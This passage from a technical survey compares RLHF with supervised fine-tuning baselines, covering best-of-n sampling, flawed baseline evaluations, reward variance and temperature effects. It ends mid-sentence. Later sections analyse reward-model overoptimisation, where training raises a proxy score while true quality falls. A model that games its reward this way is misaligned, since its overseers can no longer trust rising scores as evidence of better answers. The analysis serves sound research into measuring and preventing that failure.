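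In some cases, no stronger teacher exists. The developer of the strongest available model has no better model to copy, and people can sometimes recognise an answer that none of them could write. The "best available teacher" is then the best writers the developer can hire or the best answers the model itself can produce. If RLHF beats that baseline, the method has a real advantage in that situation.

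### The dispute since 2025

More recent work has mostly compared SFT with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, so the reward is correctness rather than a score from a model of human preferences. A common summary of the earlier findings was that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Two of the studies below dispute this by changing the SFT data but keeping the ordinary SFT loss.

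In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models failed almost completely when the prompt asked for numbers instead. To find out why, the team tested them on a version that asked for numbers but accepted only the original words. The models succeeded about as often as on the training task. They could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the command instructions, which had never varied during training.

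Giving the four moves randomly chosen names in each training example largely fixed this. Harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, also required examples with written-out reasoning. With both varied prompts and reasoning, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. But the reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with wrong answers filtered out. The result therefore shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement learning found, but it is weaker evidence that one could have skipped reinforcement learning. The team leaves open-ended writing for later study.

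Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on twelve other sets of reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve sets from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well in mathematics and worse on the other tasks. The reinforcement learning run, however, had sampled eight answers per problem, so the team made larger SFT data sets to match it:

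| What SFT matched | Training answers | Result on the twelve other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | About 15,000 | Clearly behind reinforcement learning |
| Problems solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better than with all problems, still behind |
| Correct answers | About 39,000 | Slightly behind |
| All answers, right or wrong | About 138,000 | Comparable or better |

Which of the two methods ranks higher depends on whether equal data means the same number of problems or the same number of answers. Only matching the number of problems supports the old summary. About 98,000 of the answers in the largest data sets were wrong, but including them still helped, perhaps because a failed solution can contain useful steps.

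The source of the answers mattered too. At the full size, the best mixture took 90% of its answers from the model already tuned by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a larger model, and it beat reinforcement learning. In the one-answer-per-problem tests, training on answers from Qwen3-14B alone transferred worse to other tasks than training on answers from the tuned model. A small model may therefore learn best from an improved version of itself. The strongest SFT model in this study also depended on a complete reinforcement learning run, so a full count of its training compute would include that run.

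*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for chat. It compares SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts and reference answers, with 100,000 examples from each of two data sets. SFT trained the model to imitate the reference answer token by token. The reinforcement learning method, RLSR, sampled eight answers per prompt and rewarded each for its similarity to the reference, measured by the cosine between the two texts' embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). For Qwen2.5-7B on one of the data sets, the AlpacaEval win rate was 26.34% with RLSR and 21.01% with SFT. SFT followed by RLSR gave 30.73%.

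This design answers the objection about information better than Sharma and colleagues' does, since neither method had a stronger teacher than the other. The embedding model is an extra source of knowledge, though probably a modest one. But the team tuned RLSR's learning rate for stability while using one rate for every SFT model, the batch sizes differed, and RLSR used more compute. RLSR also did not always score higher. On HumanEval, a programming test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.24 after SFT on the other data set and 56.71 or 62.80 after RLSR, depending on the embedding model.

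Of these three studies, only RLSR tests chat, and it rewards similarity to a reference answer rather than using a model of human preferences. None of them repeats the InstructGPT comparison with a stronger SFT baseline. The work on puzzles and mathematics gives good reason to vary the SFT prompts and use several answers per prompt before concluding that SFT has failed. The size of the effect for chat is uncertain because no program can filter chat answers for correctness.

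### Baselines that score too low

A paper can also choose the right baseline and report the wrong score for it. The clearest cases come from research on reasoning, because papers in that area often report accuracy for the same public models on the same tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025) re-evaluated work on mathematical reasoning and concluded that many recent findings may be too optimistic.

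Chandak, Goel and Prabhu followed with *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), an audit of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. In most of them, the starting model scored well below what its developer or independent evaluations had reported. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low scores to ordinary testing faults that can be fixed without training, such as an unsuitable sampling temperature, a poor prompt format or a program that fails to find the answer in the model's text.

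Their first example is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. The paper put the starting model's score at 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and two other papers found 63.6% and 64.8%. If the starting score is 64.3% and the scores after training stand, each gain shrinks by about 15 points, to 6 points for random rewards and between 13 and 14 for correct ones.

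A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* objected that a better test might also raise the trained model's score, leaving the gain unchanged. The authors agreed that ideally every model should take the same test, but to their knowledge the papers they audited had not released their trained models. The audit therefore shows that the published gains are unreliable, but not how large the true gains are. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that its effect often failed to appear in other model families, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, connect such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

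A similar problem may affect Hou and colleagues' study. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing earns roughly 10%, their Qwen2.5-7B model scored 9.2 before training, 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, and 45.7 after reinforcement learning. A score of 1.1 is so far below guessing that it suggests the scoring program could not read most of the answers. Wang and colleagues, using the same evaluation software, report 43.97 for the same model before training, though their prompts and scoring mode may have differed. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning could be the model learning to state its answer in a readable form. MMLU-Pro accounts for 3 of the 10 points by which reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve test sets.

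In chat, a badly run SFT model is more likely to ramble or repeat itself than to break an answer parser. Wang and colleagues found that the software they used for reinforcement learning produced SFT models that repeated themselves, so they trained the SFT baseline with a different package. If they had kept the faulty software, RLSR would probably have shown a larger lead, partly because of the software fault.

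## Is the gain due to the reward model or to reinforcement learning?

RLHF adds both a reward model and reinforcement learning to the SFT baseline, so the gain could come from either or both. If most of it comes from the reward model, simpler ways of using that model should do nearly as well. A baseline that uses the reward model without reinforcement learning can test this, but InstructGPT's comparison doesn't include one.

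Two common baselines use the reward model without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n samples several answers from the unchanged SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reward-filtered fine-tuning selects answers in the same way, then trains the model to imitate them.

| Method | Uses a reward model | Trains beyond SFT | Uses reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | No |
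| SFT with best-of-n | Yes | No | No |
| Reward-filtered fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | No |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the SFT model averages a reward of 1.0, best-of-16 sampling averages 2.2 and the RLHF model averages 2.5. Selection alone then accounts for 1.2 points of the RLHF model's 1.5-point lead, and reinforcement learning adds 0.3 beyond what 16 draws achieve. With only four draws, selection would account for less and reinforcement learning would seem to add more, so the split means little unless the paper states the number of draws.

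### How best-of-n changes the policy

Drawing n independent answers and keeping the one with the highest reward changes no weights, but the procedure still amounts to a new policy. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive its exact distribution. For an answer $y$, let $u$ be the share of the SFT model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. If answers never tie,

$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}n}(y\mid x)=n\,u^{\,n-1}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x).$$

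Best-of-$n$ sampling picks an answer if the other $n-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the chance that a single draw scores lower. Any of the $n$ draws could be the one picked, so selection multiplies the answer's original probability by $nu^{n-1}$. With $n=16$, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely as before, while one in the middle ($u=0.5$) becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

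The KL divergence from the SFT model is the average of the log of this ratio over the winning answers, $\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. For a winner, $u$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages $-1/n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling from the original policy is given by $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which for $n=16$ is $2.773-0.938$, or about 1.84 nats. The reward model doesn't appear in this formula, so sixteen draws move the policy equally far whether the reward model is excellent or meaningless. Language models repeat answers, which makes the true divergence smaller, and it is zero for any $n$ if the model always gives the same answer.

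The gain in reward depends on how widely the scores spread. If the SFT model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Under the same assumption, the largest gain any policy could achieve at a given KL divergence from the SFT model is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective achieves this gain by shifting the whole distribution towards higher scores.

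| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n gain (standard deviations) | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-n captures more than 90% of the possible gain in every row, so in this idealised case reinforcement learning can't do much better at the same distance from the SFT model. It can move further from that model, though, and it needs to generate only one answer.

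These gains assume that the same reward model selects and scores the answer. The gain will be smaller under a held-out reward model. If its scores for answers to one prompt have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's, and both sets of scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 gains $0.6\times1.77$, or about 1.06 standard deviations. RLHF has also exploited the training reward model, so both methods should be scored with the held-out one.

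### What the two methods cost

Best-of-n costs about n times as much per query as a single answer, for as long as the model is in use. RLHF costs a training run and then nothing extra. If training costs $C$, generating an answer costs $g$ and scoring one costs $s$, RLHF becomes the cheaper option after

$$\frac{C}{(n-1)\,g+n\,s}$$

queries. A popular chat service will pass that point, but a research paper won't. Testing best-of-16 on 1,000 prompts takes 16,000 answers, which is little work next to a reinforcement learning run. The expense is a good reason not to deploy best-of-n and a poor one for leaving it out of a comparison.

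### Training on the winners

Reward-filtered fine-tuning moves selection from inference to training. The developer runs best-of-n on the training prompts and applies the ordinary SFT loss to the highest-scoring answers. Preferred-FT, the baseline that Rafailov and colleagues used, also imitates preferred answers, but only those in the pairs that people labelled. A reward model can grade any number of new answers, including those the language model gives after it has improved. Sessa and colleagues point out that the rounds compound, since best-of-n applied to a best-of-n policy equals best-of-n² on the original, so two perfectly imitated rounds with n = 16 would match best-of-256.

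Drawing fresh answers after every update and imitating only the winner is close to a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that makes answers more or less likely according to their reward. In this case, the winner would get a reward of one and the others zero. "Without reinforcement learning" is therefore best read as "without an algorithm such as PPO".

*BOND* includes a fairly direct test of whether a policy gradient adds anything. On XSum, a news summarisation task, the team trained a model in three ways to match the same best-of-8 distribution, using the same reward model. One version only imitated the best-of-8 samples, one used only a policy gradient, and one mixed the two equally. The policy-gradient and mixed versions reached similar reward ranks, and the imitation-only version lagged behind. Neither the reward model nor the target can explain that gap, since all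 three versions shared them. However, the test covers only one task, and the team was developing the mixed method.

### SuperHF

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reward model was the essential part of RLHF and PPO was unnecessary. For each of 2,048 prompts in turn, their method samples 16 answers, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and takes one supervised training step on it, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

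All their models descended from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. Besides LLaMA itself, the baselines were:

- FeedME, fine-tuned on the chosen answers from 49,516 preference pairs.
- Instruct, fine-tuned on 12,379 example answers.
- Best-of-16.
- Alpaca, a public model fine-tuned on answers from an OpenAI model.

The team ran both RLHF and SuperHF from three starting points, LLaMA, FeedME and Instruct. They split the prompts in their preference data in half and fitted one reward model for training and another for testing, to avoid testing a model with the same reward model used to train it. The test used about 200 held-out prompts from each of five sources: three Anthropic sets (requests for help, harmful requests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), web questions, and instructions written by a model. The two reward models scored answers very similarly, so the split guarded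 against memorised prompts but much less against errors that both had learned from the same kind of data.

| Starting model | RLHF | SuperHF |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | No significant gain in reward | Gain |
| FeedME | Marginal gain | Marginal gain |
| Instruct | Large gain | Larger gain |

Best-of-16 beat some of the models trained from LLaMA and FeedME, but RLHF and SuperHF both clearly beat it when trained from Instruct. Training therefore achieved more than one round of selection in that case, and SuperHF did so without PPO. Two further experiments suggest that both the reward model and repeated sampling from an improving policy mattered. Drawing only one answer per prompt, which removes the reward model from SuperHF, gave considerably worse results than drawing two, and the benefit of drawing more levelled off at around 16. Scores also fell when the team selected answers to many prompts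 before each update instead of updating the model after every prompt.

The results were less clear when GPT-4 was the judge. SuperHF from Instruct had the highest overall rating of eight models, but GPT-4 preferred RLHF from Instruct in 55% of direct comparisons between the two. The team had 640 comparisons for 28 pairings, about 23 each, which is too few to distinguish a 55% win rate from a tie. The small samples could also explain the circular preferences that the team attributes to GPT-4's inconsistency.

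SuperHF's best-known figures come from a 100-run sweep over training settings, in which 37% of the RLHF runs diverged and only 15% raised the reward, compared with 85% for SuperHF. The sweep included bad settings. With good settings fixed for each method, RLHF was about as stable as SuperHF over 20 random seeds. Finding those settings for RLHF took months and hundreds of runs. SuperHF worked well almost immediately, but each run took about six times as long.

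The experiment tested a single PPO implementation, a modified version of the open-source library TRL. The results suggest that it often produced policies far from the best achievable. The RLHF model's average reward was −2.86 with no KL penalty and −1.85 with a coefficient of 0.2. In theory, removing the penalty cannot lower the best attainable reward on the training objective, and Mukobi and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training. A poor result from one PPO run is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The answers were also short, at no more than 64 tokens in the default SuperHF setup.

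Since then, opinion has moved partly back towards RLHF. Lambert recalls that many papers after ChatGPT's release approximated RLHF with limited instruction tuning, and that later work repeatedly found RLHF "and related methods" hard to do without. His book treats fine-tuning on reward-filtered answers as a core method, so his conclusion supports training on preferences more than it supports PPO.

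### When reinforcement learning falls short of best-of-n

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning only partly taught a model to routinely produce the good answers that the reward model could pick out from the SFT model's samples. They tuned GLM4-9B, an open model, on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. On four sets of reasoning problems, PPO improved results considerably less than best-of-n did with the same number of samples.

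The paper shows the best-of-n scores only in a plot, but it gives the trained models' scores as numbers. The table averages accuracy over the four reasoning sets. "Samples" is the number of answers per prompt during training. GRPO is an alternative to PPO that grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Samples | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
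| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 49.6 | 49.5 |

The SFT model scored 45.6. Switching between the two reinforcement learning algorithms changed the average by about 0.2 points at most, while using the larger reward model added between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the choice of reward model mattered more on these tasks. But on AlignBench, a test of chat in Chinese, training with the smaller reward model gave better results.

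Some of PPO's shortfall against best-of-n would be expected even with perfect training. Best-of-n samples up to 16 answers to each test problem and uses the reward model to choose among them. The PPO model gives one answer without the reward model, relying on what it learned from other problems. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model or weaknesses in the optimisation explain the gap. Best-of-n used the same reward models, but it applies them only to answers sampled from the SFT model, whereas PPO can drift towards answers that they score less reliably.

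A reward model can also be good for best-of-n but bad for policy-gradient training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a reward model's accuracy and its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the answers that the current policy is likely to give. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the differences between scores.

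Suppose an SFT model answers a prompt with B, C or D a third of the time each, and almost never with the terrible answer A. A reward model ranks them in the correct order, scoring A at −1, B at 0.50, C at 0.51 and D at 0.52. Best-of-16 will return D over 99% of the time. Reinforcement learning with $\beta=0.1$ will barely favor D, because the scores for B, C and D are so close. Even the optimal policy makes D only $e^{0.02/0.1}$, or 1.22, times as likely as B. The policy would learn much faster from a less accurate reward model that scored D at 1 and ranked B and C in the wrong order.

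Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, with other quantities fixed, the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one, although that proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer.

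The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with a strong public reward model as the gold reward. Five reward models trained in the usual way correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The team made a sixth by compressing the gold reward's scores without changing their order, which kept its rankings perfectly accurate but reduced the variance of its scores. Training with this model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the ordinary reward models raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. Across the reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

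The reward model's accuracy still matters. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxy reward models and could fall, and the team stresses that accurate reward models are not inherently poor teachers. If RLHF gives a disappointing result in a comparison with SFT, the reward model may still have contained useful information, and running best-of-n with the same reward model is a quick way to check.

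### How many samples is reinforcement learning worth?

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compares a base image model with the same model after reinforcement learning by asking how many images one must draw from the base model to match one from the trained model. The reward is an automatic check for the right objects, colours and positions rather than a model of human preferences, but the study's design would carry over to chat.

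On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges rated a single image correct for 41.2% of prompts with the base model and 68.0% after reinforcement learning. With a perfect picker, the base model needed 7.5 images per prompt to match one image from the tuned model. When a realistic picker, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, chose from 16 base-model images, its choice was correct for only 58.8% of prompts. The 16 images often included a correct one that the picker missed.

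The gain differed greatly between two kinds of prompt. For the four-fifths of prompts that did not specify a position, a person needed to look through about three of the base model's images to match one tuned image. For prompts that did, such as "one object left of another", a person found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92%. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the base model missed in 128 attempts, though the base model solved half of those when given 1,024. So for most prompts, reinforcement learning made the model succeed more often at what it could already do, but for a few it produced correct images that would be impractical to get by sampling the base model.

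The result depended heavily on the choice of judge. On the images that people checked first, best-of-16 was 5.5 points behind the tuned model. The gap was 10.8 points with a judge built like the training reward, while best-of-16 was slightly ahead with a judge built like the model that picks among the 16 samples. A chat study could have the same problem if its evaluator resembles either the reward model used in training or the model that selects the answers.

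Bhatnagar also compares computing time: best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt and the tuned model takes 1.75. At that rate, the tuned model saves enough time to make up for 1,000 hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### Sampling temperature

Part of a reward gain may come from giving less varied answers. Reinforcement learning usually concentrates a policy on fewer answers. In the *SuperHF* experiments, training without a KL penalty gave the highest reward but made the answers very similar. A strong penalty kept their variety almost unchanged but gave slightly less reward. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes an SFT model's answers less varied, without any training. At temperature $T$, the model picks each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is the token's original probability. At $T=1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and as $T$ approaches zero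 the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token:

| Answer | Reward | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bad | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Average reward** | | **1.30** | **1.72** |

If an RLHF model averages a reward of 1.80 on the same question, it leads the SFT model by 0.50 at $T=1$ but by only 0.08 at $T=0.5$. With greedy decoding, the SFT model would lead with a reward of 2.00. Lowering the temperature helps the SFT model here only because its most probable answer is also the best. When the most probable answer is dull or repetitive, a lower temperature reduces the reward.

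The evidence suggests that temperature does not explain all of the gain, at least for reasoning. *Does RLHF Scale?* reports its trained models under greedy decoding. If that includes the SFT model, as the layout of the results implies, PPO still gained 2 to 4 points with both models at the lowest possible temperature. In the image study, Bhatnagar tuned guidance, a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt and plays a loosely similar role. The tuned base model needed 7.5 images to match one from the tuned policy, compared with 7.2 at the default setting, so tuning did not narrow the gap. Neither result measures the effect of temperature on chat rewards. That would require trying several temperatures for each model on validation prompts and comparing the models at their best settings.

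Best-of-n needs its own temperature search. A higher temperature lowers the average reward but widens the spread, and the 1.77 standard deviations gained from 16 draws add more reward when the standard deviation is larger. *Does RLHF Scale?* drew its best-of-n samples at a temperature of 0.9 and decoded its trained policies greedily. Both settings are reasonable, but the comparison between the two methods also includes the difference in decoding.

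### Comparing methods on reward and KL

Because more optimisation usually brings more reward, researchers often plot average reward against KL divergence from the SFT model. Each checkpoint or value of $\beta$ gives one point, and a higher curve means more reward at the same divergence. This is a sensible way to compare settings within one method. If two PPO runs differ only in learning rate and one earns more reward at every divergence, less of that run's divergence comes from changes that don't raise the reward model's score.

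The plot can mislead when it compares different training methods. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, GRPO moved much further from the SFT model than PPO did and wrote much longer answers, but their accuracy was nearly the same. This makes GRPO look inefficient on a KL axis. Length alone can contribute to the difference, because an answer's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens.

The coefficients are also hard to compare because the two penalties measure KL divergence in opposite directions. RLHF's penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$, while SuperHF's runs from the original model to the tuned one. If the original model gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the tuned model never does, SuperHF's divergence is infinite and RLHF's may be tiny. RLHF's coefficient of 0.2 therefore doesn't restrain the model to a similar degree as SuperHF's default of 0.23, even though the values are close.

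Researchers usually use the formula to calculate best-of-n's divergence from the SFT model, but estimate RLHF's from samples. The formula overstates the divergence when answers repeat, which makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. The two methods' ranges of divergence may also barely overlap. Matching an RLHF model 10 nats from its SFT model would be impractical with best-of-n, because it would take about 60,000 draws per prompt.

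Even with the algorithm fixed, reward models can rank differently when gold reward is plotted against KL divergence instead of training time. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower divergence, although some took much longer to get there. Accurate reward models therefore look better on a plot against KL, while those with higher reward variance look better on a plot against training time. A developer with a fixed training budget needs the plot against time, but the plot against KL is more useful to one worried about losing the SFT model's other abilities.

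## Does a higher reward score mean better answers?

The optimal policy under the RLHF objective earns at least as much reward as the SFT model, no matter what the reward model rewards. The formula for that policy also gives a minimum for the gain. It rearranges to

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x).$$

Average both sides over the optimal policy's answers, and the left side becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{SFT}})$. Average over the SFT model's answers instead, and it becomes $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\|\pi^*)$. Subtracting one average from the other cancels $\log Z(x)$ and leaves

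$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}[r_\phi]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{SFT}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}\|\pi^*)\big]\;\ge\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{SFT}}).$$

The average proxy reward, the score that training optimises, therefore rises by at least $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 10 nats, the average must rise by at least one point.

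The derivation does not depend on the reward model having been trained on people's preferences. It would also hold for a reward model that counted commas, so a higher proxy reward on the training prompts does not show whether the answers improved.

The guarantee is weaker in real training because PPO only approximates the optimum. The inequality still holds for any policy that does at least as well as the SFT model on the whole objective, including the penalty, but a run can end up doing worse, as the many failed runs in Mukobi and colleagues' sweep show. The guarantee also doesn't cover InstructGPT's PPO-ptx, which optimizes a different objective.

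The guarantee is weaker still on new prompts. The exact optimum would satisfy the inequality on every prompt separately, but a real policy is a single network trained on a limited set of prompts, and an update that raises the score on those can lower it on others. A higher proxy reward on new prompts therefore shows that the gain in proxy reward generalises, but not that the answers are better.

### When the proxy rises and quality falls

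Checking quality requires a gold reward, the standard that the proxy is meant to track. Human judgment is the obvious choice, but measuring a whole training run with it takes a great many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter SFT model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

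The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple curves fit the gold score well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the SFT model, and the SFT model's own gold score set to zero,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 2 nats, the gain would be gone by 8 nats. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

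The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to 1,000 draws, and it still held when they tested it at up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy made surprisingly little difference to overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

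Gao and colleagues did most of their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably change the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. The penalty had an effect similar to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. If it holds elsewhere, a penalty can increase a reported reward gain without improving the answers.

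On single prompts the pattern is much messier than the average. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n returned with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| Draws | Answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
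| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy gave a tornado a much higher score than the correct answer, but the gold model also gave a pothole a higher score than a sponge. In this experiment the gold model is right by definition, so the curves measure how far a proxy departs from another reward model. They don't measure any further gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

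### Why random error isn't enough

The simplest explanation for the gap is noise. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ equals the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $\hat x$, the average gold reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error varies as much as the gold reward does, only half of the proxy reward gained by selecting high-scoring answers is a gain in gold reward. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy's is 1.41. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy score by $1.77\times1.41$, or about 2.5 points, and the gold reward by 1.25. The other 1.25 points come from picking answers with errors that happened to raise their scores.

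Error that is independent of answer quality shrinks the gain but cannot reverse it. Expected gold reward rises by a constant fraction of the rise in proxy score, here half, so the gold curve would keep climbing at half the proxy's slope. Noise with rare, very large errors could make the curve turn down, because the top-scoring answers would eventually be ordinary ones whose scores were far too high. Even then, the average gold reward would only sink back towards the SFT model's level. For any given size of error, answers with higher gold reward still score higher, so selecting on the proxy can't favour worse answers overall.

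RLHF can end up worse than the SFT baseline only if the reward model systematically overrates bad answers. Gao and colleagues expect this to happen mainly when optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Length, for example, may correlate with quality in the training data but not in these new answers.

The effect of a reward model's errors depends heavily on which answers it misranks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analyse the exact optimum for a reward model that puts some of the SFT model's answers in the wrong order. They assume that gold reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average equals the win rate against the SFT model. If the reward model reverses the order of the best 30% of answers and ranks the rest correctly, their formula gives a win rate that climbs to about 78% as $\beta$ shrinks, then drops towards 70%.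 If it reverses the worst 30% instead, the win rate approaches 100%, because a strongly optimised policy hardly ever gives those answers. Overall accuracy on preference pairs can be the same in both cases.

### A worked example with five answers

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give five answers to a prompt, and the proxy badly overrates two that are rare at first:

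| Answer | SFT probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Applying the optimal-policy formula to these figures, with a weaker and weaker KL penalty, gives:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Probability of c, the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
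| SFT model | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% |
| β = 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 35% |
| β = 1/6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 55% |
| β = 1/10 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 50% |
| β = 1/20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 20% |

At first, both rewards rise as the policy moves away from answer a, which is worthless. Past $\beta=1/6$, the policy mostly shifts probability from the best answer to d and e. The proxy reward rises by another 0.14, while the true reward falls by 0.27.

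An RLHF model can beat the SFT baseline and still be overoptimised. A paper that compared only the first and last rows would correctly report that RLHF tripled the reward score and raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.40, but it would miss that a less heavily optimised model would have reached a true reward of 0.67. Researchers need to compare several checkpoints or values of $\beta$ to detect overoptimisation.

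Best-of-n also raises true reward and then lowers it, but faster. True reward peaks at 0.68 with eight draws, is below the SFT model's by 100 draws, and approaches 0.10 as more draws make answer e almost certain to be selected.

The true reward can also fall without heavy optimisation. When Wahi uses a proxy that gives its highest score to the most common answer, a, the true reward declines from the start because the proxy overrates an answer the SFT model already gives often. Keeping the KL divergence small offers little protection against this kind of error.

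### How much improvement can the preference data support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should survive more optimisation. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, and the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

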